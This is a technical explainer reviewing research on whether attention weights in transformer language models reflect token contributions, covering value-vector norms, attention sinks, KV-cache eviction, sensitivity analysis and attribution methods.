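| Weight | 0.055 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Alignment | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| Weight × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.579 |
| Weight × alignment | 0.305 | 0.834 |

Over all tokens, the attention weight explains about 5% of the variance in contribution. This figure is low mostly because the first token takes a large share of the attention and contributes little. Without the first token, the weight explains 45%, far more than relative norm or alignment alone. Multiplying the weight by the relative norm raises this to 58%, and multiplying it by alignment instead raises it to 83%. The figures without the first token were nearly the same on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems: 45.5% for the weight, 58.7% with the norm and 86.3% with alignment.

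The R² of 0.449 measures how consistently a given weight, such as 0.3, corresponds to the same contribution across the model. This is a stricter test than whether the weight ranks tokens well inside one head, which these numbers don't show. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the shares against the output of the whole layer, which in this model sums 32 heads. If a head's output is at right angles to that sum, its shares add up to zero, even if its weights rank the tokens sensibly. The regression uses a single slope for all heads, so such differences between heads lower the R².

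In LLaMA-3.1-8B, large attention weights show little tendency to go with long, well aligned vectors, so the weight is a poor stand-in for all three factors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone used logarithms, which turn the product of factors into a sum, and found a correlation of −0.287 between the weight and the relative norm. The weight therefore accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the norm (0.287² ≈ 0.08), and larger weights tend to fall on shorter vectors. The correlation includes the first token, which probably partly explains why it is negative.

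The correlation between the weight and the size of the cosine was 0.147. This is weak but positive, as one would expect if the output leans towards heavily weighted tokens. Taking the logarithm requires dropping the cosine's sign, so the correlation does not show whether heavily weighted tokens support or oppose the output. The average cosine across sampled pairs of tokens was only 0.012, so supporting and opposing vectors nearly balanced. Lengths and cosines both varied most among tokens with weights below 0.2.

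Alignment matters even more within a single head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone this time measured each token's share of the head's own output and divided it by the token's attention weight. The ratio shows how far the contribution exceeds or falls short of the weight. Its correlation with the cosine was 0.949, so differences in length mattered little, which fits the nearly constant norms that Mudarisov and colleagues found.

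Alignment also concentrates the contributions on fewer tokens. With the first token left out, entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, averaged 2.61 for attention weights and 2.27 for contributions. If the logarithms are natural, these values correspond to an even spread over about 14 tokens and about 10 tokens. The same happened in the example with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

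The share is by definition the product of the three factors, so a regression on all three would give an R² of exactly 1 in any model, including one with random parameters. All of these regressions and correlations show how much the factors vary and how loosely they are related. They can't show that the share measures what matters to the model's predictions better than the weight does, because none of them depends on those predictions.

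### Removing tokens from the model

For that, Cunningham and Muça Cirone turned to removal tests. They used four models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) on texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K and FineWeb-Edu. In every head they ranked the tokens in four ways:

- by attention weight
- by weight times the norm of the projected value vector
- by the same product divided by the norm of the layer's output
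- by the absolute value of the contribution share

A token's score was its average over all the tokens that could attend to it. The experiment set the projected value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured the rise in perplexity, which should be steep if the ranking is good. It also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should raise perplexity only slightly under a good ranking.

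Contribution shares gave the best results in both directions, attention weights gave the worst, and the two norm-based rankings were in between. Adding alignment produced the biggest improvement. This agrees with the regressions on non-first tokens, and the definition of contribution share doesn't include perplexity.

The order was less clear in some tests. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed highly ranked tokens from DeepSeek-7B on FineWeb-Edu, the curve for attention weights was unusual at first, but the order later returned to normal. When they ranked tokens across all layers together instead of layer by layer, the results were less stable and contribution shares had a smaller advantage. In a separate test, they removed low-ranked tokens while LLaMA-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Ranking by contribution let them remove more tokens before accuracy fell.

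These tests are the only independent evidence here for preferring shares to weights, and there are two reasons to doubt them. As noted earlier, setting a value vector to zero is the kind of removal that most favors a contribution measure. More importantly, Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempt sink tokens from the main tests because removing them does disproportionate damage to the rankings by weight and by weight times norm. They identify sinks by a cosine above 0.95 with the token that marks the start of the text. The results therefore apply to the tokens for which the weight explained 45% of the variance, and even for those tokens the weight came last.

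The tests also rank tokens by the absolute value of their shares, so a token that strongly opposes the output counts as important. That makes sense for a removal test, since deleting such a token changes the output as much as deleting a supporting one would. But the tests don't check whether the sign of a share matters for the prediction.

### Dropping tokens from the cache

Shrinking the KV cache is also a removal test, because dropping the wrong tokens makes the model's answers worse. Many methods choose which tokens to drop by attention weight alone. H2O, for example, adds up the weights that each token has received from later tokens and drops the tokens with the lowest totals. Scissorhands does the same but counts only the weights from recent tokens.

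Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied these totals by the norm of the value vector, again computed as a sum of absolute values. They kept half of the cache and tested LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna-v1.5-7B on 16 tasks, such as answering questions about long documents. Including the norm beat H2O on 12 of the 16 tasks with both models, and beat Scissorhands on 13 tasks with LLaMA2 and 14 with Vicuna.

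Most of the gains were small. They averaged 0.4 points per task over H2O for LLaMA2 and 1.1 for Vicuna, and one task accounted for over 40% of Vicuna's total gain. On that task, H2O scored 79.1, the version with norms 86.6, and the full cache 86.5. So using the norm occasionally preserved tokens that mattered a lot.

More recently, Dehghanighobadi and Fischer (2026) found even less benefit from the norm in *DepthKV*. They removed 60% of the cache, ranking tokens by H2O's totals with and without the norm. On summaries of scientific papers, Gemma-7B's ROUGE-1 score (overlap with a reference summary) was 26.75 without the norm and 26.84 with it, compared with 39.09 for the full cache. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47% of HotpotQA questions correctly without the norm and 46% with it. On Qasper, the norm raised Llama's accuracy from 54% to 58%, but that was only four more correct answers out of 100 questions.

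Changing how many tokens each layer could keep did help. The best allocation raised Llama's HotpotQA score to 67%, close to the 72% it reached with the full cache. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer concluded that how the cache is divided between layers matters more than how individual tokens are scored. *KVCompose* also tested weighting by the norm. It reports a wide range of norms but settled on attention weights alone as "reliable and simple".

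Other recent methods do use values. *AhaKV* (2025) includes value norms but first averages them over neighbouring tokens, because the unaveraged norms vary too much from one token to the next. *SelKV* (2026) calls the attention weight "an incomplete proxy", since a token can have a high weight and a near-zero value vector. Some tokens do, but the experiments by Dehghanighobadi and Fischer suggest that correcting for this seldom changes which tokens a good method should drop.

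This is probably because weights within a head vary far more than vector norms do. If one token has a hundred times the weight of another, a 20% difference in norm won't change which one contributes more. Methods that drop tokens also need to find only the unimportant ones, and a token whose weight is close to zero has a small effect under almost any measure.

Another reason is that the norm is the wrong correction. For a given weight, the damage from masking depends on how far v_j lies from the output, not on how long v_j is. *MomentKV* (2026) makes a similar point about sets of tokens, where the error depends on how far the average value vector of the dropped tokens lies from that of the kept ones. *CAOTE* (2025) and *DropKV* score tokens by the exact change in the attention output, which depends on the direction of v_j as well as its length. In their comparisons, Guo and colleagues, and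 Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, tested only the norm, which added much less than alignment in the regressions on non-first tokens. Their modest gains are therefore not evidence against the results on alignment.

A cache also has to serve tokens that the model hasn't generated yet, so a method can fail because past attention predicts future attention badly, even if the weight measures contribution very well at each step. *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?* (2026) argues that a test isolates the effect of value-aware scores only if the estimate of future attention and the rule for selecting tokens stay fixed. The comparisons with and without the norm come close to that standard because each changes little in an existing method besides the score. Absolute performance is harder to interpret. Llama's fall from 72% to 47% on HotpotQA could come from poor prediction of future attention, from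 weights that measure contribution badly, or from giving every layer the same budget.

Guo and colleagues made one exception to their score and always kept the first few tokens of a text. These tokens have large attention weights but very short value vectors, so multiplying the two makes them candidates for removal. But removing a token masks it, and masking a heavily attended token can badly damage the output even if the token was adding little.

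## Why can the most attended token contribute so little?

In many language models, the first token of a text receives most of the attention but supplies only a small part of the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone averaged both quantities over the layers, heads and receiving tokens of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The first token had a mean attention weight of 0.708 and a contribution share of 0.142, measured against the output of the whole layer. All the other tokens together had 0.292 of the attention and supplied 0.858 of the output. Per unit of attention, they contributed about 15 times as much as the first token. (A share of 0.142 is still far above average. In a text of 500 tokens, an equal share would be 0.002.)

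The table containing these figures has identical rows for the 3B and 8B models, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. The paper's text repeats 0.708 and 0.142 for the 8B model, which suggests that the mistake is in the 3B row. The 1B model's figures, 0.632 and 0.243, also show a gap, but a smaller one.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large weight from many other tokens regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

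### Somewhere to put unused attention

The standard explanation starts with the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when no available token is relevant to token i. For instance, a head that links verbs to their subjects must still distribute its full weight when token i is a comma.

If the head spread its weight evenly, it would still add a sizeable vector to the comma's, and that vector would have nothing to do with the comma. For example, if 100 tokens have projected value vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with each other, their plain average has a length of 0.33. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral. With Gemma's median of 0.4, the length is 0.64.

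Putting the weight on a token with a tiny value vector avoids this. Let a be the weight on the sink, v_sink its projected value vector, and w_i the average of the other tokens' projected value vectors, with their weights rescaled to sum to one. Then

o_i = a v_sink + (1 − a) w_i

If v_sink is close to zero, the output is close to (1 − a) w_i. With a = 0.95, the head adds about a twentieth of what it would have added without the sink.

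Measurements of value vectors fit this explanation. In five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector had a median length between 5% and 30% of the typical length in the same head.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, describe the factor 1 − a as a gate that controls how much the head adds. They show that it has the same form as the gates that engineers build into networks on purpose:

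1 − a = σ(L − s_sink)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), s_sink is the sink's attention score, and L is the logarithm of Σ exp(s_ij) over all other tokens. Suppose the sink has a score of 8 and 100 other tokens have scores of 0. The gate is then 0.03, so the head's output is close to zero. If one of those tokens instead has a score of 10, the gate rises to 0.88. The head therefore switches on when some token matches its query well, without a separate signal from elsewhere in the network.

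A head can thus be inactive on one kind of text and active on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code but puts nearly all its weight on the sink in Wikipedia text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) suggests why inactive heads might be useful. Every attention layer mixes tokens' vectors together. Sinks slow this mixing, and too much of it over many layers would make the vectors hard to tell apart.

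### How a token becomes a sink

This accounts for why a sink is useful, but not for why it is so often the first token. The first position is special because it usually holds a beginning-of-sequence marker, has its own position encoding, and can attend only to itself under the causal mask. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested these properties one at a time on Wikipedia sequences of 64 tokens. They counted a position as a sink in a head if its average attention weight in that head exceeded 0.3.

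The marker contributes to the sink, but a sink can form without it. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the marker with the token at position 16 in Llama-3.2-3B, the marker was a sink in 43% of heads at its new position, and the ordinary token now in first position was a sink in 89%. They then left out the marker and gave the first token's key the position encoding of a random later position. The first token was a sink in 91% of heads, compared with 92% before.

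The causal mask made a much bigger difference. Kiya and colleagues forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself, as the first token must. The share of heads in which it was a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%, and in Llama-2-7B from 0.7% to 84%. They attribute this to the token receiving its own value vector unmixed, whereas most tokens receive a mixture of value vectors.

To test this without changing any attention weights, Kiya and colleagues fed the models one token repeated 64 times. All the value vectors are then the same, so averaging them gives that same vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, the massive activations that Sun and colleagues had found at sink tokens appeared at every position. When a different token was put into the sequence, these activations faded at the positions after it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, but the results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1b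 were weaker and depended on the input. Mistral also seems to rely more on the marker, because without it the first token was a sink in only 3% of heads.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, describe what happens once a token has a massive activation. Normalisation divides the token's whole vector by a number that depends mainly on the few huge entries. The other entries shrink to almost nothing, so the result is nearly the same vector in every text. In LLaMA-2-7B, the entries of the sink's normalised vector had a variance of about 0.0001 across texts, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens.

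The learned matrix W_K turns this constant vector into a key that points away from the keys of ordinary tokens (cosine about −0.55). Ordinary tokens' queries point towards the sink's key (about +0.50) and slightly away from other keys (about −0.20), so the sink gets a high score almost regardless of the text. W_V shrinks the same vector to nearly zero, so the sink contributes little despite its large attention weight.

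### Does the sink's small value matter?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information from other tokens, whereas the account so far treats a sink as passively absorbing attention, with a value vector that might as well be zero. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the sink's projected value vector had a cosine of about −0.2 with those of the other tokens, while the other tokens' vectors had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found similarly negative cosines, with medians from −0.1 to −0.2, in all five of their models. So the sink's small vector points somewhat against a direction that the other tokens' vectors share.

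Cunningham and Muça Cirone think this opposition is useful. Many small weights on irrelevant tokens can add up to an unwanted push in the shared direction, and the sink's value vector cancels part of it. To test whether the model relies on this cancellation, they gradually scaled the sink's value vector down to zero in layers 2 to 30. Perplexity rose steadily, whereas scaling down a passive sink's value vector should have had little effect.

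Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value to zero causes negligible performance loss, which supports the passive account. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a steady rise in perplexity can be small. Chen and colleagues replaced the sink token with its precomputed average and found no performance loss, so the model doesn't need the sink to carry information about the particular text. The active account could still hold, since a constant vector could cancel a constant push.

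Cunningham and Muça Cirone's other argument concerns the length of the output. If the sink's value were exactly zero, the output would keep shrinking until the sink had all the weight. They found instead that the output is shortest at a sink weight well below one. Multiplying out the formula for o_i shows how this can happen:

|o_i|² = a² |v_sink|² + 2a(1 − a) (v_sink · w_i) + (1 − a)² |w_i|²

When v_sink points against w_i, the middle term is negative, and the two vectors partly cancel if both receive some weight. Suppose the sink's value vector has length 0.2, and the head spreads the rest of its attention evenly over 100 tokens with value vectors of length 1. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the cosine is −0.2 between the sink's vector and the others, and +0.2 between pairs of the others. With these values, the output has length 0.20 at a = 1 and is shortest at a = 0.76, where its length is 0.14.

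But this minimum doesn't prove opposition. If the sink's vector were at right angles to all the others, the output's length would still have a minimum, 0.18 at a = 0.84. Opposition makes the minimum smaller and moves it to a lower weight.

The example also shows that the sink can suppress the shared direction without suppressing the output as a whole. At a = 0.76, the sink's vector cancels about 60% of the other tokens' contribution along the shared direction. But the output is longer than it would be with a sink value of zero (0.14 instead of 0.11), because most of the sink's vector is perpendicular to that direction.

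This matches Cunningham and Muça Cirone's plot for one head. The head's shortest outputs were at right angles to the shared direction or pointed slightly against it, but when the sink's value was set to zero, they all lay close to that direction. However, without the sink's value, the output is a positively weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors, which should lie close to their shared direction whether or not cancelling it helps the model. The plot therefore shows the sink's geometric effect, and only the perplexity test is evidence about whether the model benefits.

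The passive account explains most of the gap between a token's attention weight and its contribution, because the small value vector and the gate are enough to produce that gap. The active account adds a plausible correction, but results from zeroing the value vector conflict, so it is unclear how much the correction matters in practice.

### Why a small contributor can be costly to remove

A sink token that adds very little can still be indispensable because masking it, unlike zeroing its value, redistributes its attention weight to the other tokens. This has the same effect as forcing the gate fully open, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a large vector made from irrelevant tokens.

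When Xiao and colleagues tried to process very long texts with a cache that held only the most recent tokens, the models broke down once the first tokens dropped out. Keeping the first few tokens along with the recent ones largely restored performance.

If we measure a token's importance by the damage its removal causes, attention weights correctly rank sinks highly. This matters for interpreting the removal tests in which contribution shares beat attention weights, because the main ones exempted sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone dropped the exemption, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those with the largest contribution shares caused a more gradual decline.

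Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention weights "erroneously" identify sinks as the most critical tokens. But in their main tests, they count a steeper rise in perplexity as evidence of a better ranking, and by that standard attention weights give the best ranking once sinks can be removed. They can reasonably reply that they wanted to measure semantic influence, for which sinks are a distraction. Their results then support using contribution shares to rank meaningful tokens, but not everything the model needs. Qwen3-8B, for example, has several sinks that most of the rankings placed low, and the model deteriorated early when the experiment removed low-ranked tokens.

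The models' collapse is puzzling because value zeroing, which these tests used, should delete only a small vector. They may have collapsed because the tests zeroed values in every layer, including the earliest. The first token attends only to itself, so zeroing its value removes all of its attention output. If Kiya and colleagues are right that this unmixed value helps create the massive activation, zeroing it early could stop the sink from forming. Sun and colleagues had already shown that a model fails when its massive activations are set to zero. The test that scaled the sink's value down began at layer 2, so it may have left more of this process intact. This explanation is untested, but it shows how zeroing a token's value in many layers at once can do more than remove that token's direct contribution.

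### Sinks in images

Sinks also appear in vision-language models, which convert an image into tokens and feed them to a language model along with the text. People often use the attention on image tokens to infer which parts of the image the model used. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on questions about small details in large photographs. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the relevant object that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if all image tokens shared the image's attention equally. In seven of the models, these sinks received a large part of the attention on the image.

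The table shows what the sinks added in each of those seven models, at the layer where that model's sinks were strongest. The last two columns give the length of a contribution divided by the length of the full output, averaged over heads.

| Model | Visual sinks' share of in-image attention | Visual sinks' relative contribution | Text sink's relative contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
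| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

In the first four models, visual sinks received 0.29 to 0.77 of the in-image attention but supplied only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output's length. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the attention column gives shares of attention within the image, while the contribution columns give shares of the whole output. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink receives about 0.74 of all the attention from the question, so the image gets at most 0.26 and the visual sinks at most about 0.18.

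The text sink's figures are much larger than the share of 0.142 in LLaMA-3.1-8B mostly because Zhang and colleagues compared the sink's contribution with the output of each head, while the 0.142 is a share of the layer's total. When a head's output is small, even a tiny vector can make up most of it. In the example with a sink weight of 0.76, the sink's part has a length of 0.15 and the whole output a length of 0.14. Such a head adds little to the layer's total, so a sink can make up most of the head's output and still contribute little to the layer.

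Zhang and colleagues also found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the in-image attention. They then removed the visual sinks by changing only the part of each key along this direction. In the first four models, the attention returned to the text sink, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the predicted probabilities barely changed.

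This removal was harmless because the weight moved from one token with a tiny value vector to another with a similar one, so the heads' output stayed near zero. If a text has only one sink, masking it sends the weight to ordinary tokens instead.

However, the edit greatly changed what a reader would see in the attention map. Before the edit, the most attended image token was never on the relevant object in these four models. Afterwards, it was on the object in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model, because the sinks no longer outranked the object, which had itself gained no attention.

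Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers attend only within a sliding window, and in these tests the text sink was too far back for the question tokens to attend to. A few image tokens received the most attention instead, but their value vectors were of ordinary length, so they dominated the output, and removing their contribution changed its direction greatly. (A ratio above 1 in the table means the other tokens' contributions partly cancelled theirs.) When Zhang and colleagues shrank the images so that the whole prompt fitted in the window, the attention on the strongest image token fell by at least two thirds.

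Some sinks in pure language models may also have a substantial effect. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise false answers from how much attention the strongest sinks received. The classifier relied most on sinks with unusually long value vectors. This association doesn't show that the sinks caused the false answers. But together with the Gemma-4 example, it means that one can't conclude from a sink-like attention pattern alone that a heavily attended token contributes little, and has to check its value vector as well.

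### Designs that reduce sinks

A sink acts as a gate, so designers can build a gate into the model instead of relying on the first token. In gpt-oss, an extra term in the softmax denominator absorbs unused attention. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, much as Solar Open 2 does. Fu and colleagues found no sink at the first token in the models with either design. They also found that the queries and keys were more varied than in ordinary models, where the queries have to cluster near the sink's key.

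Whether attention weights then track contribution better depends on the design. With the gpt-oss method, the attention that would have gone to a sink no longer appears on any real token, which removes the largest known mismatch. In a model without a sink, the weight might explain closer to the 45% of variance that it explained in LLaMA-3.1-8B without the first token, but this is a guess until someone repeats the regression on such a model. The other tokens' value vectors would still differ in length and direction.

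Gated attention fixes the mismatch between tokens but can create one between heads, because the attention map doesn't show the gate. If the gate is 0.02, a token with a weight of 0.7 has an effective weight of 0.014. Fu and colleagues computed the average gate of every head in LLaMA-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. In all three, some heads had consistently high values and many had very low ones. Comparing weights across heads in a gated model therefore requires multiplying them by the gate first.

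## What determines how strongly one token depends on another?

A token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, so a sink with a small value vector can receive most of the attention and add little. Sensitivity is the derivative that measures how much one token's output changes in response to a small change in another token. It follows a different formula, in which the attention weight matters more. This derivative also explains how training sets the weights.

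### The effect of a small change

Take one head and two different tokens, i and j, and shift the normalised representation x_j by a small vector δ. Token j's projected value vector then changes by Δv_j = δ W_V W_O. Its key changes too, by Δk_j = δ W_K, and this changes its attention score:

Δs_ij = (q_i · Δk_j) / √d_h

According to the derivative of the softmax, a_ij rises by a_ij (1 − a_ij) Δs_ij, and the weight of every other token k falls by a_ik a_ij Δs_ij. Multiplying each of these changes by the matching value vector and adding them up gives a_ij (v_j − o_i) Δs_ij. With the change in v_j included, the output shifts by approximately

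Δo_i = a_ij [Δv_j + Δs_ij (v_j − o_i)]

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) derives the same terms for all tokens at once. The first term, the value path, is the slight change in what token j supplies. The second, the score path, is the slight change in how much attention token j receives, which moves the output towards v_j or away from it.

In the "The cat sat" example, "cat" had a weight of 0.67 and a value vector of (1, 0), and the output was (0.76, 0.33). Suppose a small change to "cat" adds (0, 0.2) to its value vector and 0.1 to its score. The value path shifts the output by (0, 0.13) and the score path shifts it by (0.02, −0.02), for a total of (0.02, 0.11). Recomputing the softmax gives a shift of (0.02, 0.12), so the approximation is good for a change of this size.

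The weight a_ij multiplies both terms, so if it is close to zero, the output barely responds to token j unless the other factors are enormous. In practice, normalisation keeps them from getting that large. Castin and colleagues point out that it keeps every input to attention within a size that depends only on the model's learned parameters, which also limits the queries, keys and values.

A large weight doesn't guarantee that any particular change matters. The matrices W_V and W_O may map δ to zero, Δk_j may be at right angles to q_i, or the effects of the two paths may cancel.

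But sensitivity is the largest response over all directions of δ, and a large weight does guarantee a response in some direction. On the value path, the response to token j is a_ij times a matrix, W_V W_O, that is the same for every token. If the weights stayed fixed, the head's sensitivity to each token would be exactly proportional to the token's weight, regardless of the length of its value vector. The score path can change the output only along one line, the direction of v_j − o_i, whereas W_V W_O normally has dozens of independent output directions. The score path therefore can't cancel the whole value path, and some change to x_j always changes the output.

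Within a head, attention weights should therefore track sensitivity better than they track contribution. The score path can still change the ranking, because its effect is larger for tokens whose values lie far from the current output. The effect of masking token j also depends on this distance, and masking it moves the output in exactly the opposite direction to raising its score.

### Very large representations

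All of this concerns x_j, which is the normalised version of h_j, the vector that earlier layers write to. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation in current language models, divides h_j by its length and rescales each entry by a learned factor. A small change to h_j therefore affects x_j less when h_j is longer. If one token's vector is 1,000 times as long as another's, the same change moves its normalised version about a thousandth as far. Any part of the change that points along h_j has no effect, since it only alters the length that the division removes.

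Sink tokens with massive activations have this kind of vector. A sink may have a weight of 0.7, but the head's output hardly responds to a small change in the sink's h_j. Sun and colleagues could break a model by setting the massive activations to zero. This worked only because the change is far too large for a derivative to describe.

### A token's effect on itself

When i and j are the same token, the change δ also alters the query, and so the scores of all the tokens that token i attends to. This adds another term to the output's response:

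Σ_k a_ik (Δq_i · k_k / √d_h) (v_k − o_i)

The weight a_ii appears only in the k = i term of this sum, so a token can strongly affect its own output while giving itself almost no attention. Suppose it gives half its attention to each of two other tokens, with value vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the output is zero. If a small change to token i raises the first token's score by 0.2, the output moves to about (0.1, 0). The residual connection also carries token i's vector forward without using attention, so a_ii is a poor guide to how much a token depends on its own earlier representation.

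The query term is also why the sizes of the other factors matter. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the sensitivity of standard attention has no upper limit if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a token i that attends evenly to all tokens, whatever their representations. The other tokens' representations can then be arbitrarily large and far apart, and the larger they are, the more a tiny change in token i's query shifts the output.

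### When attention is concentrated or spread out

The derivative of the weight a_ij with respect to its own score is a_ij (1 − a_ij). It is highest, at 0.25, when the weight is 0.5, and falls to about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99 or 0.01. A softmax with nearly all its weight on one token is called saturated. In a saturated softmax, small changes in the scores barely change the weights, but changes in that token's value vector still pass almost fully into the attention head's output.

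Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, extend this to changes in all the scores together. If a₁ and a₂ are the two largest weights, the weights as a whole change by at most

a₁ (1 − a₁ + a₂)

per unit of change in the scores, with both changes measured as the length of a vector. The limit is 0.5 when two tokens have half the weight each. It is 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.01 for an even spread over 100 tokens. On attention maps from ViT-L, a transformer for images, this limit differed from the true value by only 3.5% on average.

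When attention is spread over many tokens, changing any single score therefore has little effect on the weights, but many small changes can add up. With 100 equally weighted tokens, raising one score by 0.1 moves about 0.1% of the attention. Raising 50 scores by 0.1 and lowering the other 50 by the same amount moves about 5%. A change to token i's query can cause this kind of combined shift because it affects every score at once.

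### Why large changes are different

Raising a score by Δ multiplies the odds a_ij / (1 − a_ij) by e^Δ. If token j has a weight of 0.001 and its score rises by 8, the odds grow by a factor of nearly 3,000 and the weight becomes 0.75. Extrapolating linearly from the derivative at the original weight would give only 0.009.

Replacing a word can change a token's key completely, so jumps like this can happen. For example, a head that searches the text for a certain name might give an unrelated word a weight of 0.001. Changing the word's vector slightly has almost no effect on the output, and neither does masking the word, because there is so little weight to redistribute. But if the word were replaced with the name, that position could receive three quarters of the attention. The output therefore depends on which word is at that position, and neither sensitivity nor the removal effect shows this.

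A near-zero attention weight shows that the head made little use of the token at that position, but a different token there might have received a larger weight.

### A comparison with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of how much the score path matters for predictions in a trained model. Leave-one-out, a removal test on a whole model, masks one input token at a time and records the change in the predicted class's score. This takes one run of the model per token, so researchers look for approximations that need less computation.

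Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, going backwards until it reaches the tokens. You et al. compared two versions that treat attention differently. AttnLRP gives half of a head's share to the values and half to the attention weights, then passes the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes the whole share through the values.

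They used BERT models trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, on single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. They also tried holding the weights constant in only some of the 12 layers and using AttnLRP in the rest. The table gives the correlation with leave-one-out, averaged over texts.

| Layers with weights held constant | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
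| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

On SST, ignoring the score path more than doubled the correlation, and nearly all the gain came from the second half of the model. You and colleagues conclude that holding the weights constant helps most in middle and late layers. The IMDB results support this only weakly. Holding the weights constant in layer 9 alone raised the correlation to 0.28, but doing so in the last two layers lowered it to 0.20, and the highest correlation, 0.30, came from holding them constant in the first seven to nine layers.

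The results are evidence that AttnLRP's estimate of the score path is worse than no estimate, not that the score path hardly matters in the later layers of BERT. Leave-one-out masks tokens, so the benchmark includes changes in attention. A method that ignores these changes can match the benchmark better only if the other method estimates them badly.

You et al. suggest that the derivative causes the problem. If several tokens have large but similar scores, the attention looks flat and the derivative barely distinguishes them, although removing one of them may have a big effect. AttnLRP's softmax rule has another problem. It multiplies each score by a derivative, which approximates the effect of moving the score to zero, whereas masking moves it to minus infinity. Zero also isn't a meaningful reference point, because adding 5 to all of a token's scores leaves every attention weight the same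 but changes how much relevance the rule gives to each score.

The fault may also lie in how AttnLRP divides relevance in half. You et al. show that the result depends on the order of multiplication. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, but multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. CP-LRP avoids both this halving in attention and the softmax rule, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the fault.

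CP-LRP doesn't do better on every test. In one that deletes tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP did better on IMDB (6.75 against 6.36). Even the correlation of 0.52 corresponds to only about 27% of the variance in the leave-one-out effects.

### Different weights, same output

The attention weights also contain information that the head's output doesn't. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) all give an output of 1, so the values and the output alone aren't enough to determine whether the middle token had all of the attention or none.

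*On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that different attention weights can produce the same output whenever a text is long enough. Let d_v be the length of a value vector before the output matrix. A text of n tokens has n weights per receiving token. Keeping the output fixed imposes at most d_v independent conditions on these weights, and requiring them to sum to one adds another. At least n − d_v − 1 directions remain in which the weights can change without affecting the output. The softmax makes every weight on an available token positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. With d_v = 64, as in BERT, a text of 1,000 tokens leaves at least 935 such directions.

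The paper proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and calls the rest effective attention. Some effective weights are negative because the calculation doesn't require them to form a distribution. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical below 64 tokens and increasingly different above that. Effective attention lacks raw attention's peaks at the [SEP] marker in BERT's middle layers and at punctuation in layers 10 to 12.

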